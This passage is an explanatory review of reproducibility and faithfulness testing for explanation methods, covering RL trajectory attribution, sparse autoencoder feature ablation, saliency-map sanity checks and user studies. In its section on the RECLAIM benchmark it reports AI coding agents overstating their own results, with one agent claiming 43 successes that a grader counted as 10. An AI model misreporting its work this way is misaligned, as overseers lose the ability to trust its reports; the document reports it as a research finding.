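The other replication is by Feng, Bot and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducibility Study of "Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories"*. They also had the original code for the grid game and wrote their own for Seaquest and HalfCheetah. They tried other ways to cluster the trajectories, ranked the trajectories within a cluster, and expanded the human study. Their results supported the method in both the original and new experiments, but the human study suggested that people find its explanations harder to interpret in more complex environments.

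The two verdicts conflict less than they appear to. Feng and colleagues judge whether the method works overall, while Abdel Sadek and colleagues judge each claim in each environment. A method that usually works could pass the first test and fail several parts of the second. The teams also tested different environments. One of the two failures on the initial state value was in Q\*bert, which Feng and colleagues did not test.

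HalfCheetah was in both studies, so the choice of environments can't fully explain why their results differed. But both teams had to write the HalfCheetah code themselves and could easily have made different choices about training. They may also have set different standards for success. In the original HalfCheetah results, seven of the ten retrained agents had a lower value than the original agent and three had a higher one. One team could reasonably count that as support for the claim, while another could count it as a failure to support it.

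The results of the human studies are also consistent with each other. People did fairly well in the grid, where they can see a whole route at a glance. Trajectories are harder to interpret in Seaquest, where they are series of game screens, and in HalfCheetah, where they involve the forces on six joints. Even if a method picks out the right training data, it may be of little use to people who can't interpret it.

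### What the paper left out

Abdel Sadek and colleagues blame missing information for the large differences between their numbers and the original ones. The biggest gap was in the code, and they had to write everything outside the grid game themselves, from loading the data to assigning credit. Even the grid game's code had no proper way to fix the random seed, so they couldn't expect to get the same clusters by rerunning it.

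The data were another problem. The replication's Seaquest clusters had a very different shape from the original's and a different number of data points. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that they used a different game mode or source of recordings than the original, since the original paper specifies neither. Deshmukh and colleagues also don't say how many pieces they got when they cut their Seaquest trajectories into 30-step pieces, though that number would have been easy to check.

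The original paper gives a formula for averaging the embeddings, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues wondered whether the actual code did something more complex. A different average could easily change the clusters. If a submarine refills its oxygen during 3 of the 30 steps in a piece, those steps contribute only a tenth of a plain average, and the other 27 may determine the piece's cluster. An average that gives more weight to unusual steps might put the piece in a different cluster.

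Training length was also unclear. Deshmukh and colleagues trained the Seaquest and HalfCheetah agents until performance reached "saturation", but didn't define the term. One team might stop when the score hasn't improved for 10,000 steps, and another might wait for 100,000. This matters more here than in an ordinary performance test, because the method compares separately trained agents. If one agent's training stops too early, its actions may differ for that reason alone, and researchers using the method would attribute the difference to the missing cluster.

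Another gap is in the method's last step, which needs a distance between actions. Deshmukh and colleagues only assume that one exists. In HalfCheetah, actions are sets of forces, so one can be subtracted from another, but it is less obvious how far "left" is from "up and fire".

The published Seaquest results don't seem to fit the obvious distance measure for a game, which counts all different actions as equally far apart. The agent trained without cluster 5 chose a different action from the original agent in 93% of situations, and removing cluster 5 changed the dataset summary the least. Under that measure, cluster 5 should have won every time it was a candidate and received about 93% of the credit, but it received 31%. Either the code used another distance or the two percentages come from very different situations, and a team working from the paper alone would have to guess which.

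Another problem was that the HalfCheetah environment relied on mujoco-py, a library that is no longer maintained and is difficult to install on newer Apple computers. Abdel Sadek and colleagues spent a lot of time looking for compatible versions of other libraries. This may not have affected the results, but it left less time for experiments.

We can't tell from the replication whether the method would have worked with better documentation. The method may not work well in complex environments, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues also call its effect questionable for this reason. To find out, researchers would need to run the original code with several seeds, then replace one implementation choice at a time with the replication's version. If the original code gives stable results and a particular replacement changes them, that choice is the likely cause. If the original code's results already vary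 widely between seeds, better documentation wouldn't have been enough.

### Where to measure: an unreported choice in language model research

A single missing detail can matter even when the rest of a method is standard. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (Noël, August 2026) demonstrated this with the features that sparse autoencoders find inside language models.

To find out whether a feature matters, researchers often switch it off and measure how much the model's prediction of the next token (a word or part of a word) changes. If h is the model's internal state at some token, a is the strength of the feature there, and d is the direction that represents the feature, the new state is

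h − a × d

The size of the effect is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the predictions before and after, which is 0 if they are identical.

A feature can be active at hundreds of tokens, so researchers have to choose where to measure its effect. They usually pick the token where the feature is strongest. But the autoencoder determines how strong a feature is at each token, so researchers comparing two autoencoders may end up measuring at different tokens. Any difference in the effect could then come from the text rather than from the autoencoders.

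Noël first checked six autoencoders that Google had released for one of its Gemma models. For each pair of autoencoders, Noël matched the features that represent nearly the same direction and compared the tokens where they were strongest. Depending on the pair, only 30% to 48% of the matched features were strongest on the same token.

To measure the consequences, Noël trained six autoencoders for each of two models. All six started from the same initial weights so that a feature with a given number would mean roughly the same thing in each. This avoids the numbering problem that affects trajectory clusters. Each autoencoder differed in one training choice, such as the learning rate or the order of the texts.

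The study then calculated how much of the variation in measured effects came from autoencoders disagreeing about particular features. For example, feature 12 might have a larger effect than feature 40 according to one autoencoder and a smaller effect according to another. These are the results for the same features, measured in two ways:

| Model | Each autoencoder's own strongest tokens | Shared tokens |
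|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 7.6% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 11.9% | 2.4% |

Nearly all of the apparent disagreement disappeared when the measurements used the same tokens. The 0.0% means the remaining disagreement was too small to detect, not that there was none.

The figures depend on the choice of shared tokens. With a second selection rule, the result for Gemma-2-2B was still 0.0%, but Gemma-3-1B had 6.3%, so its improvement was only about half as large. The comparison also had to leave out features that weren't active at a common token in all six autoencoders. These made up 45% of the features in one model and 65% in the other. Noël found that position tends to matter more for the kind of features left out, but the same correction can't be applied to them.

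As the test set grew from 96 to 1,536 passages, the share of features that were strongest on the same token in two Gemma-2-2B autoencoders fell from 18.1% to 10.0%. A larger test set contains more tokens on which a feature could be strongest, so there is more room for disagreement.

Other unreported choices can reverse a conclusion. Noël compared the rarest features of a trained autoencoder with similarly rare features of a random one. The trained features had about 0.68 times the effect of the random ones, but dividing each effect by the size of the change to the model's internal state raised the ratio to 1.69. Both differences were statistically significant. The two calculations measure different things, so a reader needs to know which one a paper used.

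Noël reviewed five published papers that switch off single features. Only one specified the token where it took the measurement, and that token was picked by hand. The other teams may have chosen their tokens carefully without mentioning it, but nobody could rebuild their measurements from the papers alone. Noël's earlier draft had the same omission, and its main conclusion, that a feature's importance isn't a property of the feature, no longer held after the correction.

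Even a detailed description of a method may not be enough to reproduce its results. Noël rebuilt another team's detector for features that respond to a single token, following the team's exact specification. The rebuilt detector found such features less than half as often as the original paper reported, and Noël couldn't explain why.

### Can AI agents rebuild published results?

Rebuilding a method takes a lot of work, which is one reason why few teams do it. AI agents that write and run code could make it much cheaper. In September 2026, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, tested four such agents on 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a major machine learning conference. For each paper, the agent had to obtain one central result within a set tolerance and a limited budget of computing time. The difficulty depended on what the original authors had released:

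| What the authors released | What the agent had to do | Best success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | Run the code | 41% (14 of 34 papers) |
| Code and data | Train the model, then test it | 27% (9 of 33) |
| No code | Write the code from the paper | 15% (5 of 33) |

The first two rows are close to reproduction, in the terms used for human teams, and the last is close to replication. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest success rate in the first two rows and Muse Spark 1.2 in the last. Across all four agents, 73 of 400 attempts succeeded.

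The lower rate without code fits the trajectory attribution case, but the missing code may not be the only cause. Papers with released code may also be written more clearly or address problems that are easier to rebuild. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the difference between the first and last rows was statistically significant, but the difference between the first two was not.

Even with the code, agents sometimes tested the wrong released file, such as a different version of the trained model. For seven papers, a released configuration file or model description contradicted the paper about a setting. A team with the code and a team with only the paper could then both follow their instructions exactly and get different results.

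The most common mistake was to write the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. This happened in 63 of the 400 attempts, including 38 of the 132 without released code. In successful attempts, agents usually checked the new component against a reported number before using much computing time. Human teams can do the same if papers report intermediate results. For trajectory attribution, the number of trajectories in each cluster would help a team catch wrong clusters before it retrains any agents.

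More computing time probably wouldn't have helped much, because failed attempts used only 29% of their budget on average. For the 12 papers with the largest budgets, the agents used about 6% of the available time and succeeded in 1 of 48 attempts.

The agents' reports were also unreliable. MiniMax-M2.7 reported 43 successes, but the grader, another language model, counted only 10. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported 19, and the grader counted 27. Human graders who scored the same attempts without seeing the model grader's scores mostly agreed with it about which had succeeded.

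These results don't show the limits of current AI, because Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini due to cost, and each agent tried each paper only once. In another 76 attempts, the agent followed the method faithfully but got a number outside the tolerance. No human team repeated the same experiments on the same computers, so we can't tell how many of these mismatches came from the agent and how many from the seed, the hardware or an error in the paper.

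Explanation methods may be harder for AI agents to check than the papers in *RECLAIM*, where each task had a single number to match. A claim such as "clusters represent meaningful behaviours" has no such number, so someone would first have to decide what result would count as success.

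## Does agreement show that an explanation is correct?

Agreement does not show that an explanation is correct, because a method can give agents the same explanation for reasons unrelated to how the agents work. Disagreement doesn't prove a method wrong either, since the agents may work differently. Researchers have therefore checked explanations by planting features for a method to find, altering games to see whether a claim holds up, building a system whose workings they know completely, and asking people to use the explanations.

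### The argument from agreement

When similar agents get similar explanations, it is tempting to reason as follows:

1. If two agents work in the same way and the explanation method is faithful, their explanations will agree.
2. Their explanations agree.
3. Therefore, the method is faithful.

The conclusion doesn't follow, even if the first two statements are true, because an unfaithful method can also produce agreement. These are the results to expect from three kinds of method:

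| Method | Two agents that work in the same way | Two agents that work differently |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Agree | Usually differ |
| Responds only to the input | Agree | Agree |
| Produces mostly noise | Differ | Differ |

Agreement can still be evidence of faithfulness, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often an unfaithful method would also produce agreement. Suppose a researcher initially gives a method a 50% chance of being faithful and expects a faithful method to produce agreement 90% of the time. Seeing agreement raises the probability of faithfulness to only 53% (0.9 / 1.7) if an unfaithful method would produce it 80% of the time, but to 90% if an unfaithful method would produce it only 10% of the time.

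The first statement is also hard to apply. Researchers rarely know that two agents work in the same way, and equal scores don't establish it. They also need a definition of "faithful", for which *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes two conditions. An attribution's scores must predict the effects of interventions on the model within a set tolerance, and the interventions must be of a kind that the model's training covered. Without the second condition, an attribution could correctly predict an agent's erratic responses to unfamiliar screens and still reveal little about normal play.

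### Methods that ignore the agent

An edge detector is an image filter that marks sharp changes in brightness. It doesn't use the agent, so in Breakout it would give every agent the same sensible-looking outlines. Adebayo and colleagues found that some popular saliency methods produce maps that closely resemble an edge detector's.

Their weight randomization test can expose such methods:

1. Make a saliency map for a trained network.
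2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers and make a new map for the same image.
3. Do the same for the next layer down, and continue until the network has lost everything it learned.
4. Compare each new map with the original.

If the maps barely change when the network's weights are randomized, the method isn't responding to what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues also randomized one layer at a time to see which layers a map depends on. In a second test, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorized more than 95% of the labels, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

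Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed these tests. Guided Backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero at each layer on the way back to the image, failed because its maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random.

A map of a network's gradients can show the edges in an image even if the network's weights are random. Suppose a network slides a 3 × 3 filter of random weights over an image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at each pixel then depends only on the filter's weights and on which nearby results were positive. Where the image is uniform, the pattern of positive results is the same everywhere, so all the pixels have the same gradient. At an edge, the pattern changes and the gradient changes with it.

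Explanations other than saliency maps also have this problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis seemed to find activity related to emotions. The paper lists reports of similarly plausible results from random networks, including some from sparse autoencoders and methods that search for the circuits behind a behaviour. It recommends treating random networks as a null hypothesis, so that a finding counts only if it is clearly stronger in the trained network. This takes little extra work, because random networks need no training.

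### What a failed test means

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that a method can fail the weight randomization test because of the images rather than the method itself. For example, a picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit. A random network's map may well highlight the digit, and a trained network's map should too, so the two could look alike even if the method is faithful.

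Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which a correct map would look different from a random network's map. In one task, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the digit and another to identify the addition, both with 99% accuracy. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the added shape for the second, and neither map looked like the random network's. Guided Backpropagation also highlighted the right object when a network had to classify one of two photographs placed together.

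Guided Backpropagation therefore responds to training in at least some tasks. But plain gradients also passed, so the test couldn't show which method was better. Yona and Greenfeld suspect that the test is too weak to distinguish most existing methods from one another.

Their design would work well for agents. Two agents could see the same screens but earn rewards for different objects, and a good method should then produce different maps.

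### Testing the maps of Atari agents

Huber and colleagues randomized the weights of DQN agents in four Atari games. They tested five methods that cover or alter parts of the screen, and most produced maps that clearly depended on the weights. The main exception was Noise Sensitivity, the method from *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*. Its maps depended relatively little on the output layer, which has the most direct influence on the agent's choice.

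The cause seems to be the formula. Noise Sensitivity blurs a patch of the screen and scores it as half the sum of the squared changes in the actions' outputs. A patch can therefore score above zero even if blurring it doesn't change the chosen action's output. For example, if blurring a patch raises another action's output from 1 to 3 and changes no other output, the patch scores ½ × 2² = 2. When Huber and colleagues counted only the chosen action, the maps became much more sensitive to the weights. Using black patches instead of blur made little difference.

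LIME's high similarity score on one of the three metrics was probably due to how it segments the screen, not to the agent. It divides the screen into segments before it tests the network, so the maps for a trained network and a random one have the same boundaries and score as similar on a metric that compares edges. Two agents' LIME maps could agree for the same reason.

A saliency map can depend on the agent's weights and still highlight the wrong pixels. To check for this, Huber and colleagues hid the whole screen and then revealed it 84 pixels at a time, starting with the most salient. If the map highlights the pixels that matter, the agent's output for its original action should recover quickly.

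The results depended heavily on how they hid the pixels. When they replaced the pixels with random values and measured the agent's preference for its chosen action over the others, random maps had a slightly higher average score than every standard method in two of the four games. The differences were tiny compared with the variation between screens, so random maps probably weren't better, but the methods did no better than chance in those two games. Different settings improved some methods' scores, but those versions did about as badly as random maps when they replaced the pixels with black.

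This test needs no retraining, but it has many versions, which can give different answers. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that three ways of measuring faithfulness can each rank the same explanations differently. A researcher who reports only one measure could therefore make a method look better or worse than it is.

### Why disagreement doesn't refute a method

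Different explanations can both be correct if the agents work differently, like two Breakout agents that tunnel through opposite sides of the wall.

Two different explanations of one agent can both be partly correct. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* discusses overdetermination, in which a network has several pathways that are each enough to produce the same behaviour. Suppose an agent moves left if the ball is on the left or if an arrow points left, and both are true on a certain screen. Covering only one of them doesn't change the move. A method that covers them one after the other will find a change only at the second step, so it will attribute the move to whichever it covers second.

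This is also a reason to be careful with agreement. If the method always covers the ball first, it will credit the arrow in every agent of this kind. The explanations will agree perfectly, but all of them will leave out the ball.

### Planting a feature

Researchers can test whether an explanation method detects a certain feature by training an agent to depend on that feature. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* describes such an experiment. The researchers added a few pixels to the top of each screen, and the brightness of these "hint pixels" showed which move a strong expert agent would most likely make. They then trained agents to predict the expert's moves, which the agents could read from the hints. Control agents trained the same way, but their hint pixels had random values, so they had to use the rest of the screen.

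Both kinds of agent scored at or above human level, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching them play. The saliency maps differed clearly in all three games. The overfit agents, which had the useful hints, focused on the hint pixels.

The researchers also showed videos of one overfit agent and one control agent playing Breakout to 31 students, first without saliency maps and then with them. They asked which agent had the more robust strategy:

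| Answer | Without saliency maps | With saliency maps |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Overfit agent | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

After seeing the maps, 18 of the 31 students correctly concluded that the control agent was more robust, up from 11. Without the maps, 21 students had thought that the overfit agent mainly used the ball. After seeing them, 21 said that it mainly used the hint pixels, so at least three students noticed the pixels but didn't conclude that the control agent was more robust.

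The maps probably helped, but everyone saw the plain videos first, so some of the improvement could have come from watching the agents a second time. A group that watched the plain videos twice would have shown how much of it did.

Hint pixels are also easy to find, because they are always in the same place and indicate the answer by themselves. A real agent may depend on the speed of the ball or on a combination of objects. A method can find an obvious feature and still have a serious flaw. Noise Sensitivity found the hint pixels, but it responded least to the output layer in Huber and colleagues' test.

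Planting features requires training new agents, and the results don't directly apply to the agent someone wants to explain. For other kinds of data, *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) constructs artificial images, time series and tables with known correct explanations, and scores methods by how closely their explanations match the correct ones.

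### Changing the game

Another approach is to derive a prediction from an explanation and test it by changing the situation. Recolouring the bricks in Breakout was a successful example, but Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found that such tests were rare. Of the 90 papers they examined, 11 used saliency maps as evidence for claims about agents, making 46 such claims in total. Of these claims, 40 proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three came with further experimental evidence. For one of the three, this was just saliency maps from more games, while the other two had experiments that changed the input.

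Some claims were too vague to test, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues recommend dividing each claim into three parts: what is salient, what the agent has learned, and what it does as a result. For example, a claim could be that the bricks are salient because the agent has learned to recognize a partly built tunnel, and that it therefore aims the ball at the tunnel.

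They tested three claims about agents trained with A2C, using versions of Breakout and Amidar whose state they could edit. They could move a whole object and let the game draw the new screen, whereas covering pixels can create screens that would never appear in the game.

The first claim was about tunnels. If the agent recognized tunnels in general, the saliency should have followed the tunnel when the bricks moved sideways. Instead, the saliency weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right. It still depended on location when the ball and paddle also moved left.

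This is good evidence against the claim, but the saliency map may still have been correct. The agent could have learned to aim at tunnels only in certain places. If so, a faithful map should change when the tunnel moves. Recording where the agent sends the ball after the tunnel moves would help settle this.

The second claim was about Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The score display was often as salient as the player's character, so the agent might have been using the score to guide its route. Atrey and colleagues tried four changes to the display:

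- resetting it to zero every few steps
- replacing it with random numbers
- freezing it
- making it count down

All four changes affected how much reward the agent earned, usually because it died earlier, so the score display mattered to the agent. But the display's saliency stayed close to its usual pattern under every change, and the correlations between the change in saliency and the change in reward were only 0.04 to 0.27. The maps correctly showed that the score mattered, but they were almost no help in predicting how much a change would hurt the agent.

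The third claim was that the Amidar agent had learned to watch for nearby enemies, since closer enemies seemed to be more salient. Over 1,000 frames, the relationship between distance and saliency was weak or absent for all five enemies. The clearest correlation was −0.275. The −0.298 reported for another enemy is probably a misprint, since its p-value of 0.35 fits a correlation of −0.030. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies, every correlation was between −0.07 and 0.04, and none was statistically significant.

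They conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting explanations but can't confirm them. This seems right, although three claims are too few to show how often published explanations are wrong. Testing each claim also requires a separate experiment in a game that researchers can edit. The edited states may be unfamiliar to the agent, even if they are possible in the game.

### A console whose workings are known

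Trained networks usually have no known correct explanation to check against, so *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) uses a complex system that people understand completely, the Atari 2600 console. The idea comes from a 2017 study by Jonas and Kording, who applied standard neuroscience methods to the processor on which the Atari's chip is based. The methods found patterns that looked meaningful but did not reveal how the processor was organized.

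Many attribution methods need gradients, which a console doesn't naturally have. Its program either jumps to another instruction or doesn't, and a sprite (a movable object such as a spaceship) is at one position or the next. Maier and colleagues rewrote the console so that it produces the same results but also has gradients. For example, the new version reads a memory cell by multiplying that cell by 1 and all the others by 0, then adding them up. The sum equals the requested cell's value, and its gradient is 1 for that cell and 0 for the rest.

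For yes-or-no decisions, they use a smooth approximation in addition to the exact value:

output = smooth value + (exact value − smooth value)

The software treats the part in brackets as a constant when it calculates gradients. The smooth values cancel out, so the output is exact, but the gradient comes from the smooth version. This gradient is a substitute for the true one and depends on the choice of approximation.

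Two independent versions of the console both matched an established emulator on all 64 games tested, down to every byte of memory and every pixel.

Maier and colleagues give a small demonstration in Space Invaders, where the joystick moves a cannon. The joystick affects the screen through a whole-number position, so the ordinary gradient is zero, and anyone relying on it would wrongly conclude that the joystick has no effect. When Maier and colleagues let the position vary smoothly between pixels, 100% of the gradient for pushing right fell on the cannon. Working backwards from a movement to the right, they got +35.7 for pushing right, −35.7 for pushing left and 0 for up and down, which matches the real controls. They did not study a trained agent, and they have not yet used the console to score attribution methods.

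The zero gradient is an example of agreement on a wrong explanation. Two teams could both calculate it correctly and conclude that the joystick does nothing.

The demonstration shows that the console can expose a wrong attribution, but the successful method had an advantage because its designers knew that the position was the obstacle. It is also unclear how much the console can reveal about explanations of agents, because an agent that plays on it would still have a network that nobody fully understands. A method that works on a hand-written program may not work on a network.

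The project took about 137 hours of active work over 29 days, and AI coding agents wrote large parts of the code. Others can now use the code for free, so testing more methods should take much less work.

### Can people use the explanation?

Even a correct explanation is of little use if people draw the wrong conclusions from it. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could identify an agent's goal. They trained four DQN agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different goal: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as quickly as possible.

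They recruited 100 people online. Each question showed a screen from the game with an explanation of one agent's decision, and people had to choose the agent's goal from the four options, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Everyone answered four questions for each of four explanation methods, then rated from 1 to 5 how well they had understood each method's explanations.

| Method | What people saw | Correct answers | Average understanding |
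|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset Similarity Explanation | A video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| TRD Summarisation | A description and chart of the rewards it expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Optimal Action Description | A description of its next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| SARFA | A saliency map for its next action | 22.5% | 3.23 |

Only the video was clearly better than guessing for all four goals. TRD Summarisation reached 50.5% for the agent trying to lose a life but was close to chance for the others. That agent was the only one with negative rewards, so people could identify it from the minus signs alone.

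With SARFA, the most popular answer was wrong for every goal. Yet in Huber and colleagues' tests, SARFA was the best method for finding the pixels that affect an agent's preference for one action over another. A saliency map may therefore be fairly accurate about the next move and still not help people recognize the agent's goal. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) found a similar gap for explanations of classifiers. In its experiments with 1,150 people, none of the faithfulness metrics tested seemed to predict which methods would help people.

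People could have recognized the agent's goal just by watching it play, without learning which features it depends on, so the video's success doesn't show that it was a more faithful explanation. Showing some people a randomly chosen clip of the same agent would test whether selecting a similar situation helps.

People judged their own performance poorly. They rated their understanding of the action descriptions almost as highly as their understanding of the videos, but got far fewer answers right with the descriptions. When they were "very confident" about an answer based on an action description, they were right only 20.8% of the time.

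*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) had already argued against relying on such ratings. Ratings measure people's opinions of an explanation, and the wording of the questions or the choice of participants may easily affect them. The paper recommends measuring what people can do with an explanation, and compares several tasks. Predicting an agent's next action is easy to score, but people may guess it without the explanation, and it reveals little about long-term plans. Predicting its next sub-goal could be more informative, but there is no agreed definition of a sub-goal.

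The task of identifying an agent's overall goal has a right answer, but researchers have to design several reward functions and train an agent on each. Towers and colleagues trained each of their agents for 10 million steps and paid participants £5 each, or £500 in total. The task also can't fairly test an explanation that just states the agent's goal, even though a user might need exactly that.
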